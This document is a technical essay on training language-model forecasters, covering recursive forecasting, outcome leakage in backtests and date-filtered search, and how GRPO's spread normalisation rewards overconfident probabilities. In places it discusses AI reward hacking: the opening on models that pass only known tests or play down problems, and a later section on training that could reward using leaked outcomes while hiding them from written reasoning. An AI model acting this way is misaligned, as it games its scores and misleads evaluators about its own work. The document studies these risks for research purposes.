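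Arun's proposal is meant for "myopic fitness-seekers", models that care mainly about doing well by some measure, such as reward or influence, within a short period of calendar time. AI systems could plausibly have such motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that current systems routinely write code that passes only the known tests, train on test data and play down problems to score well. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like the pursuit of a good score for its own sake. Requiem's behaviour could have other causes, too. A model that wanted to please its users would also write polished long-range forecasts, and Arun says the proposal would not help with that.

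Replay can reward a six-month forecast within seconds, so a model that favors quick rewards has good reason to forecast well during training. After training, people will ask it about events that really are six months away. It should still forecast well unless it can tell these questions from replayed ones, perhaps because the dates are later than any it met in training. In that case, it can infer that no score based on the outcome will arrive soon, and it again has an incentive to impress.

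### One forecast scored by the next

Recursive forecasting replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. In August, the developers ask Requiem to predict the answer it will give in September. In September, they ask it to predict its October answer, and in October they ask it who will win the election. They reward each answer a month later, by comparing the August and September answers with the next month's answer and the October answer with the election result.

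Suppose the numbers are probabilities that one candidate wins, the penalty is the squared gap, and the candidate does win:

| Date | Model's answer | Compared with | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 60% | September's answer, 68% | 0.0064 |
| 7 September | 68% | October's answer, 75% | 0.0049 |
| 7 October | 75% | The result, 100% | 0.0625 |

Working backwards from the event shows why honest answers should score best at every step. The event itself determines October's score, so the best October answer is the model's real probability. The best September answer is the October answer the model expects on average. For a rational forecaster, this equals its September probability, because its current belief should already account for any change it can foresee.

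*Martingale Score* (2025) treats this property as the mark of rational belief. It measures how far language models depart from it by checking whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next update.

Suppose Requiem's best estimate in August is that the candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and that the September polls are equally likely to move its forecast to 80% or 40%. If it answers 60%, the penalty is 0.04 either way. If it answers 70%, the penalty is 0.01 or 0.09, an average of 0.05. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts of later forecasts for the same reason it rewards honest forecasts of events.

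The chain depends on the last comparison. If the developers never scored October's answer against the election, Requiem could forecast 50% every month without penalty. Arun therefore requires developers to keep control of the reward until the final step, and treats tampering with the recorded outcome as a separate danger.

The scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods that adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it:

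*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the current estimate, *V*(*s*′) is the next one, *r* is any reward received in between, *γ* discounts the future and *α* sets the size of the adjustment. In the election chain, *r* is 0 before the result and *γ* is 1, so the adjustment is *α* times the gap between successive forecasts. With *α* at 0.1, September's forecast of 68% would raise August's from 60% to 60.8%.

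Ye and colleagues' method, by contrast, scores every forecast on the final outcome. A forecast made in August would receive its penalty in November, either 0.16 or 0.36 depending on who won. The chain's rewards come sooner and are less random, but they are only as good as the later forecasts. This suits Requiem, whose one-month forecasts are already reliable. A model that is still learning to forecast would mostly learn from the early rewards to agree with its own later mistakes, until enough questions had resolved to correct them.

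Arun mainly wants to get good forecasts from a model that can already make them. If the model understands the scheme and seeks the reward, it might forecast well before any training on the chain.

### Bias along the chain

A long chain can magnify a small bias if the bias affects every answer. If Requiem isn't good at judging elections, its October answer will suffer, and the earlier answers will inherit that error without adding to it. But a bias toward optimistic numbers can add to the error at every step. Suppose each answer is 3 percentage points above the model's honest expectation of the next one. If the real probability is 60%, October's answer is 63%, September's is 66% and August's is 69%. A year-long chain with monthly steps would start at 96%.

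Arun models such a bias as a small bonus for higher probabilities, added to the expected score, and notes that it compounds linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score. Despite the exponential compounding, each step raises the forecast less under the log score. With a bonus of *B* times the stated probability *p*, each step adds *B*/2 under the Brier score and *Bp*(1 − *p*), which is never more than *B*/4, under the log score. Over three steps, a bonus that raises a 60% forecast to 69% under the Brier score raises it only to about 64% under the log score. The same bonus raises a 5% forecast to 14% under the Brier score and 6% under the log score.

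Training should reduce the bias, because an answer that is regularly 3 points too high produces a visible gap at every step. A longer chain lets the bias grow larger but also gives training more chances to correct it. Arun leaves open how quickly training would correct the bias, which depends on how strong the bias is and how efficient the training is.

### Why the model must believe the promise

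When recursive forecasting is used to draw out abilities the model already has, it works only if the model expects the promised comparisons to take place. If Requiem expects a different grader, it will write what it thinks that grader will score highly.

The model doesn't need to be certain that the promised score will arrive. If Requiem assigns a 20% probability to receiving it and otherwise expects no reward at all, every expected penalty shrinks to a fifth, and the honest answer still has the smallest. Arun suggests that occasional scoring might therefore work almost as well. But if the other 80% is the chance of an immediate grader who rewards polish, the model has a strong reason to write for that grader, especially where the grader prefers a bolder number. Arun thinks credibility could be a fairly big problem for developers without a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

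### The missing test

Recursive forecasting is still a proposal. Arun reports no experiment, and there appears to be no published test of it as of early December 2026.

The closest tested system is an agent called Milkyway, which Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*. Milkyway forecasts the same open question several times, compares its notes from each attempt, and writes guidance for the next. On a question about migration into Hebei province, it first forecast 35.2, using the wrong statistic. Its guidance then directed it to the right data, and its last forecast was 5.24. The true answer was 4.48. A version without the guidance still forecast 27.18.

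Between four days and one day before resolution, Milkyway's score rose 9 to 13 points more than that of the same agent without stored guidance, in four comparisons on 28 to 35 questions each. Later forecasts can apparently expose faults in earlier ones before anyone knows the outcome. But Milkyway changes only its written guidance, not the model's weights, and it never rewards one forecast for matching the next.

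Part of Arun's proposal would be easy to test by replay. Researchers could take an environment with dated news, such as Ye and colleagues', train one copy of a model on its own next forecasts and another on final outcomes, and compare the two at long horizons. This would show whether the chain teaches good forecasting and how fast bias builds up. Researchers would learn little about a model like Requiem, because replay delivers every reward at once. They would have to run a chain on live questions and wait for the results to see whether it can motivate a model that cares only about the next month.

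## Keeping the outcome hidden from the model

Replay training gives quick rewards because the outcomes are already public. Trainers therefore have to hide each outcome from the model until it has answered. The outcome can leak through later news articles, the model's memory or the question itself, so blocking the articles isn't enough.

### Leaks through memory and search

A model's training text often contains reports of both an event and its consequences. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a loan announcement and the sharp rise in the company's share price that followed. A model that has learned the two together can recall the rise when someone asks it to predict the market's reaction, even if that exact question never appeared in its training text.

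Trainers usually keep the outcome hidden by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because the press had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody changes the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

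A model that can search the web has more ways to find the answer. Search engines let users restrict results to pages dated before a certain day, but a page may have changed since its listed date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such restrictions on old forecasting questions. The first four examples below come from that paper, and the last comes from Paleka and colleagues.

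| Route | Question or search | What the restricted search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Updated page | Whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024 (asked in November 2021) | A missile database first published in 2017, with entries up to 2023 |
| Sidebar | The same question | A 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023 |
| Wrong timestamp | Whether another country would join NATO before 2024 (asked in November 2021) | A page with 2020 as its last update that mentions Finland joining in 2023 |
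| Telling absence | Whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024 (asked in October 2021) | A timeline of the conflict that runs to 2025 and lists no war |
| Search ranking | "wuhan", limited to before December 2018 | Prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic |

A single web page can reveal the outcome a model is supposed to forecast. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that replays the news day by day, and in one run they let the agent use the search engine Brave. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, the agent searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a fan wiki page that was dated 9 January but listed all three medallists from the race on 8 February.

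### Leaks through the question

A question's wording can also contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from news articles and told it not to reveal the answers. Even so, more than 40% of the questions they had selected at that stage contained the answer word for word.

Other questions are so specific that nobody would ask them unless the event had happened, which makes the answer easy to guess. Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from news reports, includes one about whether someone would find a body in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts of this kind to answer over 80% of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions correctly.

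During training, one question can reveal the answer to another. A model already rewarded for naming the winner of an election can infer that the same candidate won their party's primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this leak, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it does not reproduce the task of forecasting events further ahead.

### Questions that resolve early

Knowing that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because nobody could establish a "no" until 2040.

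Suppose trainers have 100 questions, each asking whether some event will happen within five years. Thirty of the events will happen, six each year. A question resolves "yes" as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the five years are over.

| Years since the questions were asked | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | Share of "yes" among resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
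| 3 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If the trainers collect the resolved questions after one year, they get about six, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who sensibly gave each event a 30% chance would average a Brier penalty of 0.49 on those six, while a model that always gave 100% would have no penalty. Training on them would teach the model to predict "yes" whenever a question has a distant deadline. A leakage filter for web pages would not detect this problem, because every question and recorded answer is accurate.

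The bias can also favour "no". In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the answer as "no", but a "yes" could not have come before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew they had already resolved.

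Their remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. In the example, the trainers could wait the full five years, or they could ask whether each event will happen within one year. With the one-year version, all 100 questions would resolve on time, six as "yes" and 94 as "no", and the right average forecast would be 6%. But the model would practice only one-year forecasts.

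### How much date-restricted search gives away

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and wrote 10 to 20 searches for each, limited to pages from before the question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, but a third of them contained later information. The language model gpt-oss-120b rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (a direct answer).

Google returned at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions, and at least one that gave either the answer or a strong hint for 71%. DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions, did worse, at 55% and 81%. About 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025, probably because the older pages had more time to change. Using recent questions therefore reduces the problem but does not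 remove it.

The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all after its knowledge cutoff and all with at least one page that gave the answer:

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Strong hints or direct answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Direct answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

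The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, little better than a constant 50% forecast, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages, which made it look like an excellent forecaster. An ordinary backtest would probably show a smaller gap, because the experiment used only questions with a known leak and gave the model the leaking pages without the clean ones. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. Human reviewers gave the same rating as the model on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the other ratings differed by one step.

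*OWE-Bench* (2026) gives a better idea of the effect in ordinary use. It tested a model's forecasts on 150 resolved Polymarket questions, with search allowed. When search results were filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market price by 0.052 on the Brier score. When the model instead saw snapshots of the pages as they were at the time, it only matched the market.

Leaked pages also influence the model's reasoning. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026) split each model's written reasoning into separate claims and checked when each claim first became public. They weighted each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when the claim is added to different sets of the other claims. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, leaked claims made up less than 1% of the total weight without search and between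 16.7% and 18.5% with date-restricted search.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore what it knows about events after a given date, trainers could have it forecast decades of past events. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models and up to 477 Metaculus questions, about 200 of which had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on the older questions than on the new ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars get heavy news coverage, which may make their outcomes harder for models to ignore.

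*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leak more later information when the prompt says "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when it explicitly tells them to use only information from before that date. Both prompts set the same limit, so the models seem to be reacting to the wording and to lack a stable way of determining what they should know at a given date.

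Training models to respect the date limit helps more. The method described in *TEMPO* (2026) cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The measure detects later facts that a model cites, but may miss an outcome the model uses without mentioning it.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

To check whether a model has memorised outcomes, people often compare its scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) showed that this comparison cannot measure leakage.

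They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the outcomes. For each model, they split the questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how far its forecasts beat the crowd's. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score, which would count as leakage by the usual standard.

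The cause was recency. A model has more information about the situation just before its cutoff, and that information goes out of date as events move on. Its forecasts should therefore be better for dates near the cutoff, but the outcomes for those dates are also the most likely to have entered its training text. A fall in performance after the cutoff can come from outdated information or from outcomes no longer appearing in the training text.

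A little algebra shows why more data would not help. Let *m* be the average penalty measured on questions from before the cutoff, *m*₀ the penalty the model would have had using only legitimate information, and *L* the reduction due to leakage. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*.

The backtest measures only *m*. If *m* is 0.15, then *m*₀ could be anything from 0.15, with no leakage, to 1, the worst possible Brier score, so the leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Scoring a million more questions would measure *m* more precisely but would not narrow that range.

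A backtest may still leak outcomes when a model scores the same on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the older questions were harder, a model with no leaked information might score 0.22 on them and 0.18 on the newer ones (lower is better). Leakage that lowered the older score by 0.04 would then make the two scores equal.

This also makes Li and colleagues' figure of 52% less certain, because part of the remaining gap could come from recency. They compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran until about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose text ended in September, scored 0.204. Using the same questions rules out question difficulty as the cause, but DeepSeek's later text could have helped by covering the run-up to the events as well as the outcomes.

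### How a partial leak inflates the score

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome. If the honest forecast is *h*, the outcome is *Y* (1 or 0) and the strength of the pull is *w*, between 0 and 1, the model reports

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*.

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

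*p* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*).

The Brier penalty is the square of that error. Writing *b*₀ for the honest penalty (*h* − *Y*)², the leaked forecast has a penalty of (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The saving is therefore

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

With *w* at 0.5, the factor *w*(2 − *w*) is 0.75, so a half-strength leak gives the model three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. With *w* at 0.3, the leak gives 51%. Suppose a model would honestly forecast 40% for an event that then happens, for a penalty of 0.36. A half-strength leak moves the forecast to 70% and lowers the penalty to 0.09, a reduction of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36.

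How much a leak reduces the penalty also depends on the honest forecast, *b*₀, so leakage matters most when the outcome is a surprise. If the honest forecast for an event that happens is 90%, a half-strength leak reduces the penalty by less than 0.01. If the honest forecast is 10%, the same leak reduces it by 0.61, about 80 times as much. An average leakage rate across all questions can therefore hide a large effect on the few questions that best distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

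Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model on the same text, plus a set of news-style documents. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions, and the second copy's had those outcomes removed. The first copy's advantage was close to zero on questions with no planted documents, about 0.01 on those with one, and 0.063 on those with 64. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions. It also assumes that leaked information never misleads, which will sometimes be false.

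### Two ways to measure leakage

Separating leakage from recency requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources for it.

A known cutoff date offers one way to detect leakage. A model's legitimate knowledge should become less useful gradually, but the model cannot have memorised outcomes from after its training text ended. A sudden worsening of its scores exactly at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage. In the planted experiment, the copy that had seen the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the right date, while the other copy showed only 0.012. The jump was about twice the average benefit on the individual planted questions, because the documents had also shifted the model's forecasts on other questions. The jump therefore shows leakage near the cutoff, but its size is not the right correction for the whole backtest.

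The other source is a control model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes. If the suspect model's average penalty rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, and the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions, then 0.04 of the suspect model's 0.06 rise is due to recency and the other 0.02 is due to leakage. Adding that 0.02 to the suspect model's penalty on the older questions gives a corrected penalty of 0.17. The control can be a weaker forecaster overall, because only the changes in penalty matter, but its legitimate knowledge must decline with recency in the same way as the suspect model's. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B when the control was the well-matched GPT-5, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

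Most of the apparent leakage in the leading models tested disappeared under these methods. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose advantage over forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A comparison with models from other companies found a smaller drop of 0.034, which could have been chance. The other models may still have some leakage, because the tests could reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11.

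### Leakage during training

These methods can correct a test score, but they can't undo what a model has learned from leaked answers. The best direct evidence that leaks harm training is the OpenForesight experiment, in which Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, many with the answer in the text. This made the model a worse forecaster. Training it with the same settings on the same number of questions, with these leaks removed, improved its forecasting.

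Rewriting or rejecting questions that gave away the answer removed about 90% of the leaks, and a simple text search found the rest. The search could not catch hints that avoided the answer's exact words, so some of these may have survived.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that the model learned shortcuts from the unfiltered questions. If the correct name often appears in the background paragraph, a model can earn rewards by copying a name from it without understanding the events. That habit doesn't help on questions without the leak. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

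Leakage in training can make a forecaster worse. A developer might not notice if the test questions have the same leaks, because leakage in a test makes a forecaster look better than it is.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it keeps out | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive | Later changes to pages | Search ranking, if the search tool is newer than the archive | Misses pages that nobody saved |
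| One-month buffer | News from the last month before the resolution date | Answers that became public earlier than that | Loses the most recent legitimate evidence |
| Layered filters | Most leaking pages | A small share of pages, spread over many questions | Discards many clean pages |
| Live questions | Nearly everything, since no outcome exists yet | Very little | The wait for the outcome |

The first three defences control what the model reads. They do nothing about memory, questions that reveal the outcome, or early resolution, so trainers also have to choose and check their questions carefully.

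A frozen archive stores pages as they were on a known date. Goel and colleagues used 7.36 million news articles, let the agent open only those published up to the simulated day, and blocked its web access. They also chose a search model that had finished training in mid-2025, so knowledge of 2026 events could not affect the ranking. This precaution is worthwhile because search rankings can reflect later events even when the pages are old. *OWE-Bench* took its snapshots from a present-day search engine, which slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent later.

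Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, compared an archive with filtered web search. The archive held about 20 million news pages, all captured before the forecast date, and ranked them using only statistics from those pages and some old Wikipedia articles. For the web search, a language model read each page and withheld it if it contained later information or its timing was unclear. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Across eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that the two sources gave together. Adding web search helped most with technology, health and culture, where the important information is often on company or regulator websites. For trainers who can accept some gaps, an archive seems the best starting point.

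The language model that screened the pages did not see the question or the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the filter described in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reads both. In one case, that filter blocked a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct predictions while keeping incorrect ones biases the evidence against the right answer.

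The one-month buffer that Chandak and colleagues used is simpler. It protects against small dating errors, but not when a question's date comes from an article that reported the event long after it became known. Some answers are also predictable long before anyone announces them. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country a health agency would review for measles in April 2026, because public evidence already pointed to Mexico in November 2025. For every question, they looked for the earliest date on which someone could have been certain of the answer. This is a better safeguard than a fixed buffer, but it takes more work.

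*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined four filters. The search engine applied a date limit, a language model checked the content of each result, the data tools returned nothing dated after the forecast, and the system blocked web pages likely to show the resolution. A different language model then audited 2,272 search results and found 341 leaks. The content check had caught 320 of them but had also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of all the clean ones. Only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecasting model contained a leak, but these leaks affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the model had searched the web. A low leakage rate per page can still mean a high rate per question, because the model reads many pages for each question.

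Zhang and colleagues checked the model's reasoning as well as its sources. Their system checked every claim for leaked information, searched again when it found any, and based the final forecast only on claims that passed. Compared with date-restricted search alone, this cut leakage by 83% to 89% on older questions and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Like other checks on written reasoning, it can't directly detect an outcome that influences the forecast without appearing in the text.

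Live questions avoid nearly all of these problems, but they resolve too slowly to provide much training on long-range forecasts. A sensible compromise would be to train on an archive with carefully screened questions and keep a smaller set of live questions for testing. If a model does well in replay and much worse on live questions of the same kind, leakage is one of the first explanations to check.

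### What leakage could teach about honesty

None of these studies trained a model on leaked outcomes and then measured its honesty, so the effect is a matter of inference.

In a backtest, the prompt gives an earlier date and calls for a forecast. A model that has already learned the result gets the best score by using it, and gets no extra credit for disclosing that. Reporting the result with near certainty is honest about the model's belief, but training could still reward the model for presenting a memory as a prediction.

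If trainers also penalised any mention of later events, the highest reward would go to a model that used the outcome and left it out of its reasoning. Li and colleagues found something that looks similar in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. These models' reasoning was almost entirely free of later facts (98.8% of it passed the check), yet they showed more signs of using leaked outcomes than the other models did. The gap between their scores on old and new questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others. But nobody had trained these models on leaked forecasts, and recency may account for some of the gap. The models may also have been unable to tell that the outcome was influencing them, much as a person who knows how a film ends struggles to judge how predictable it was. In that case, their reasoning would be a poor guide to the forecast but not dishonest.

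The formula for partial leaks suggests that training could strongly teach a model to use them. Suppose a model samples four answers to a question under GRPO, the honest forecast is 10%, and the event happens. Three of the answers are 10%, and the fourth, which uses a half-strength leak, is 55%. The fourth scores 0.46 above the group's average, so training strongly reinforces whatever produced it. The reward for using a leak is largest on surprising events, because an honest forecast gives them a low probability.

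Questions that leak the outcome could teach the model a different habit, inferring what the question writer already knows. On a live question, nobody knows the answer yet, so this habit gives the model no information. The model might still forecast confidently, because confident forecasts scored well in training.

One possible remedy, apparently untested, is to let the model flag questions whose outcomes it has already seen, and to drop those questions without penalty. Trainers could ask it to state each outcome, so that it couldn't use the option to avoid hard questions. This would remove the reward for hiding what it remembers, but wouldn't help with leaks it can't recognise.

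## Scoring forecasts so that reporting one's real probability pays

A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it reports its real probability. But the training algorithm has to convert scores into updates to the model, and one common step in that conversion rewards exaggeration, even when the questions are clean and the outcomes are well hidden.

### How dividing by the spread rewards exaggeration

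The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. If an answer earns *R*, the group's mean is *R̄* and its standard deviation is *σ*, the answer's advantage is

(*R* − *R̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely.

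The division puts all questions on a common scale, which can stabilise training. In forecasting, though, the spread of the rewards also depends on what happens. Take an event with a real probability of 80% and a group of two forecasts, 80% and 90%, with the negative Brier score as the reward:

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
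| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 90%, also divided by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

If only the mean is subtracted, reporting the honest 80% scores better on average than reporting 90%, because the occasional large losses from saying 90% outweigh the frequent small gains. Dividing by the spread makes the losses and gains the same size. The result then depends only on how often each forecast is closer to the outcome, and 90% is closer four times in five, so it scores better than the honest 80%.

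In a larger group the distortion is milder, but it remains. Ye and colleagues worked out which report the training favours when the group is very large. Let *q*(*k*) be the real probability of outcome *k*, and let *σ*ₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's various reports would earn if *k* happened. The favoured probability for *k* is proportional to

*q*(*k*) / (*σ*ₖ + *ε*).

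Suppose the model's reports cluster tightly around the right answer, 80%, with a small standard deviation *s*. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)². Near 80% this changes by about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for each unit of *p*, so the rewards have a spread of 0.4*s*. If the event does not happen, the penalty is *p*², which changes by about 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per unit, so the spread is 1.6*s*. Ignoring *ε*, the weights are

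"yes": 0.8 / 0.4*s* = 2/*s*  and  "no": 0.2 / 1.6*s* = 0.125/*s*.

That is a ratio of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The honest odds were 4 to 1.

The reports then drift towards 94%. Once they cluster there, the target odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and after that to 256 to 1. In general, the target odds are the honest odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. Reports therefore move towards 100% for any event more likely than not, and towards zero for any event less likely than not.

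Switching to the log score doesn't help. Near 80%, its rewards have a spread of *s*/0.8 when the event happens and *s*/0.2 when it doesn't, so the ratio is again 1 to 4. Every smooth proper scoring rule has this ratio at 80%. For 80% to be the best report on an 80% event, raising the report slightly must lower the score four times as much when the event fails to happen as it raises the score when the event happens. This four-to-one difference makes the rule proper, and dividing by the spread cancels it.

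### What happens in real training runs

Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and rewarded a minimal model with the log score. With the division, the model gave 99%, the highest number available, for every category with a rate above one half, and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

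They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on the results of real biology experiments. The model estimated the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect the activity of a set of others. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes", was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

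News forecasts show the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts in the 0–10% and 90–100% ranges, compared with 7.9% for one trained without it. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the first model described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered exactly 0. But removing the division led some of the second model's answers to switch into Chinese partway through or break up into fragments. Penalties for gibberish made this less common.

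With more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. They tested their models on Forecast-Dojo, their replay environment of Polymarket questions. Many of the questions have several options, so they used a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every option and runs from 0 (best) to 2. Giving all options equal probability scored 0.771, and the model scored 0.731 before training. After training on the log score with the division, it scored 0.779, worse than before and slightly worse than equal probabilities. After the same training without the division, it scored 0.687. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two runs.

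The fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the spread. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update then points in the direction the scoring rule is meant to produce. With *G* samples per question, its size is 1 − 1/*G* of what it would be without the subtraction, or 15/16 for their groups of 16. Two other standard algorithms, PPO and RLOO, never divide by the spread, and both produced well-calibrated models in Bereket and Leskovec's tests. The proof assumes that every sample in a group is based on the same evidence. This is no longer true when the model searches separately for each sample, so the proof does not guarantee that the finished system will be calibrated.

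Smaller design choices can also make a scoring rule improper. To avoid infinite penalties, Ye and colleagues' version of the log score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. If a model's real probability for an outcome is 0.05%, it therefore gets the same penalty when that outcome happens whether it reports 0.05% or 0. The model can then improve its expected score by reporting 0 and adding the 0.05% to another outcome. The effect is tiny, and their main runs used the Brier score, which needs no such limit.

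The reward for not answering matters more. Afifi and colleagues give a reward of 1 minus the Brier score for a forecast and 0.55 for failing to submit one. The reward for an honest forecast averages at least 0.75, even at 50%, so answering is always the better choice. If the reward for not answering were 0.80, the model would do best not to answer whenever it believed the probability was between about 28% and 72%.

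### Evidence not found and evidence misreported

A forecast can be wrong because the model missed something or because it gave the wrong number for what it had found. Ye and colleagues separate these errors with three probabilities. The first, *q*, is the best possible forecast from all the news available on the forecast date. The second, *q*ᴴ, is the best possible forecast from the articles the model actually found, and *p* is the probability it reports. For a yes-or-no question under the ordinary Brier score, the average penalty in excess of what *q* would have earned is

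E[(*q* − *q*ᴴ)²] + E[(*q*ᴴ − *p*)²].

The two terms are the information gap and the reporting gap.

For example, a model reads several articles about a merger that together justify a 70% chance of approval. It misses another article that was equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 50%. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model reports 80%, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total is 0.05. Reporting 70% would have removed the reporting gap, leaving a total of 0.04.

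A model that reports 70% here is honest, even though it has missed an important article. Failing to find evidence is a limit on what the model knows, unless it deliberately avoids looking. Only the reporting gap can contain dishonesty, because it measures the model's report against the evidence the model had.

But much of the reporting gap may be honest error, because the gap is measured against the best possible inference from the articles, which the model may not have made. The model could misjudge the articles and sincerely believe the 80% it reports, or it could believe 70% and still report 80%. The gap is 0.01 in both cases, and we can't tell them apart from the outcome of the merger.

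Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, trains a model both to gather evidence and to forecast. The model makes 16 separate attempts for each question and date. In each attempt, it can search a dated news archive, read articles and run short Python programs before giving a probability for every option. The reward is the attempt's negative Brier score, minus any penalty for badly formatted answers or calls to tools that do not exist.

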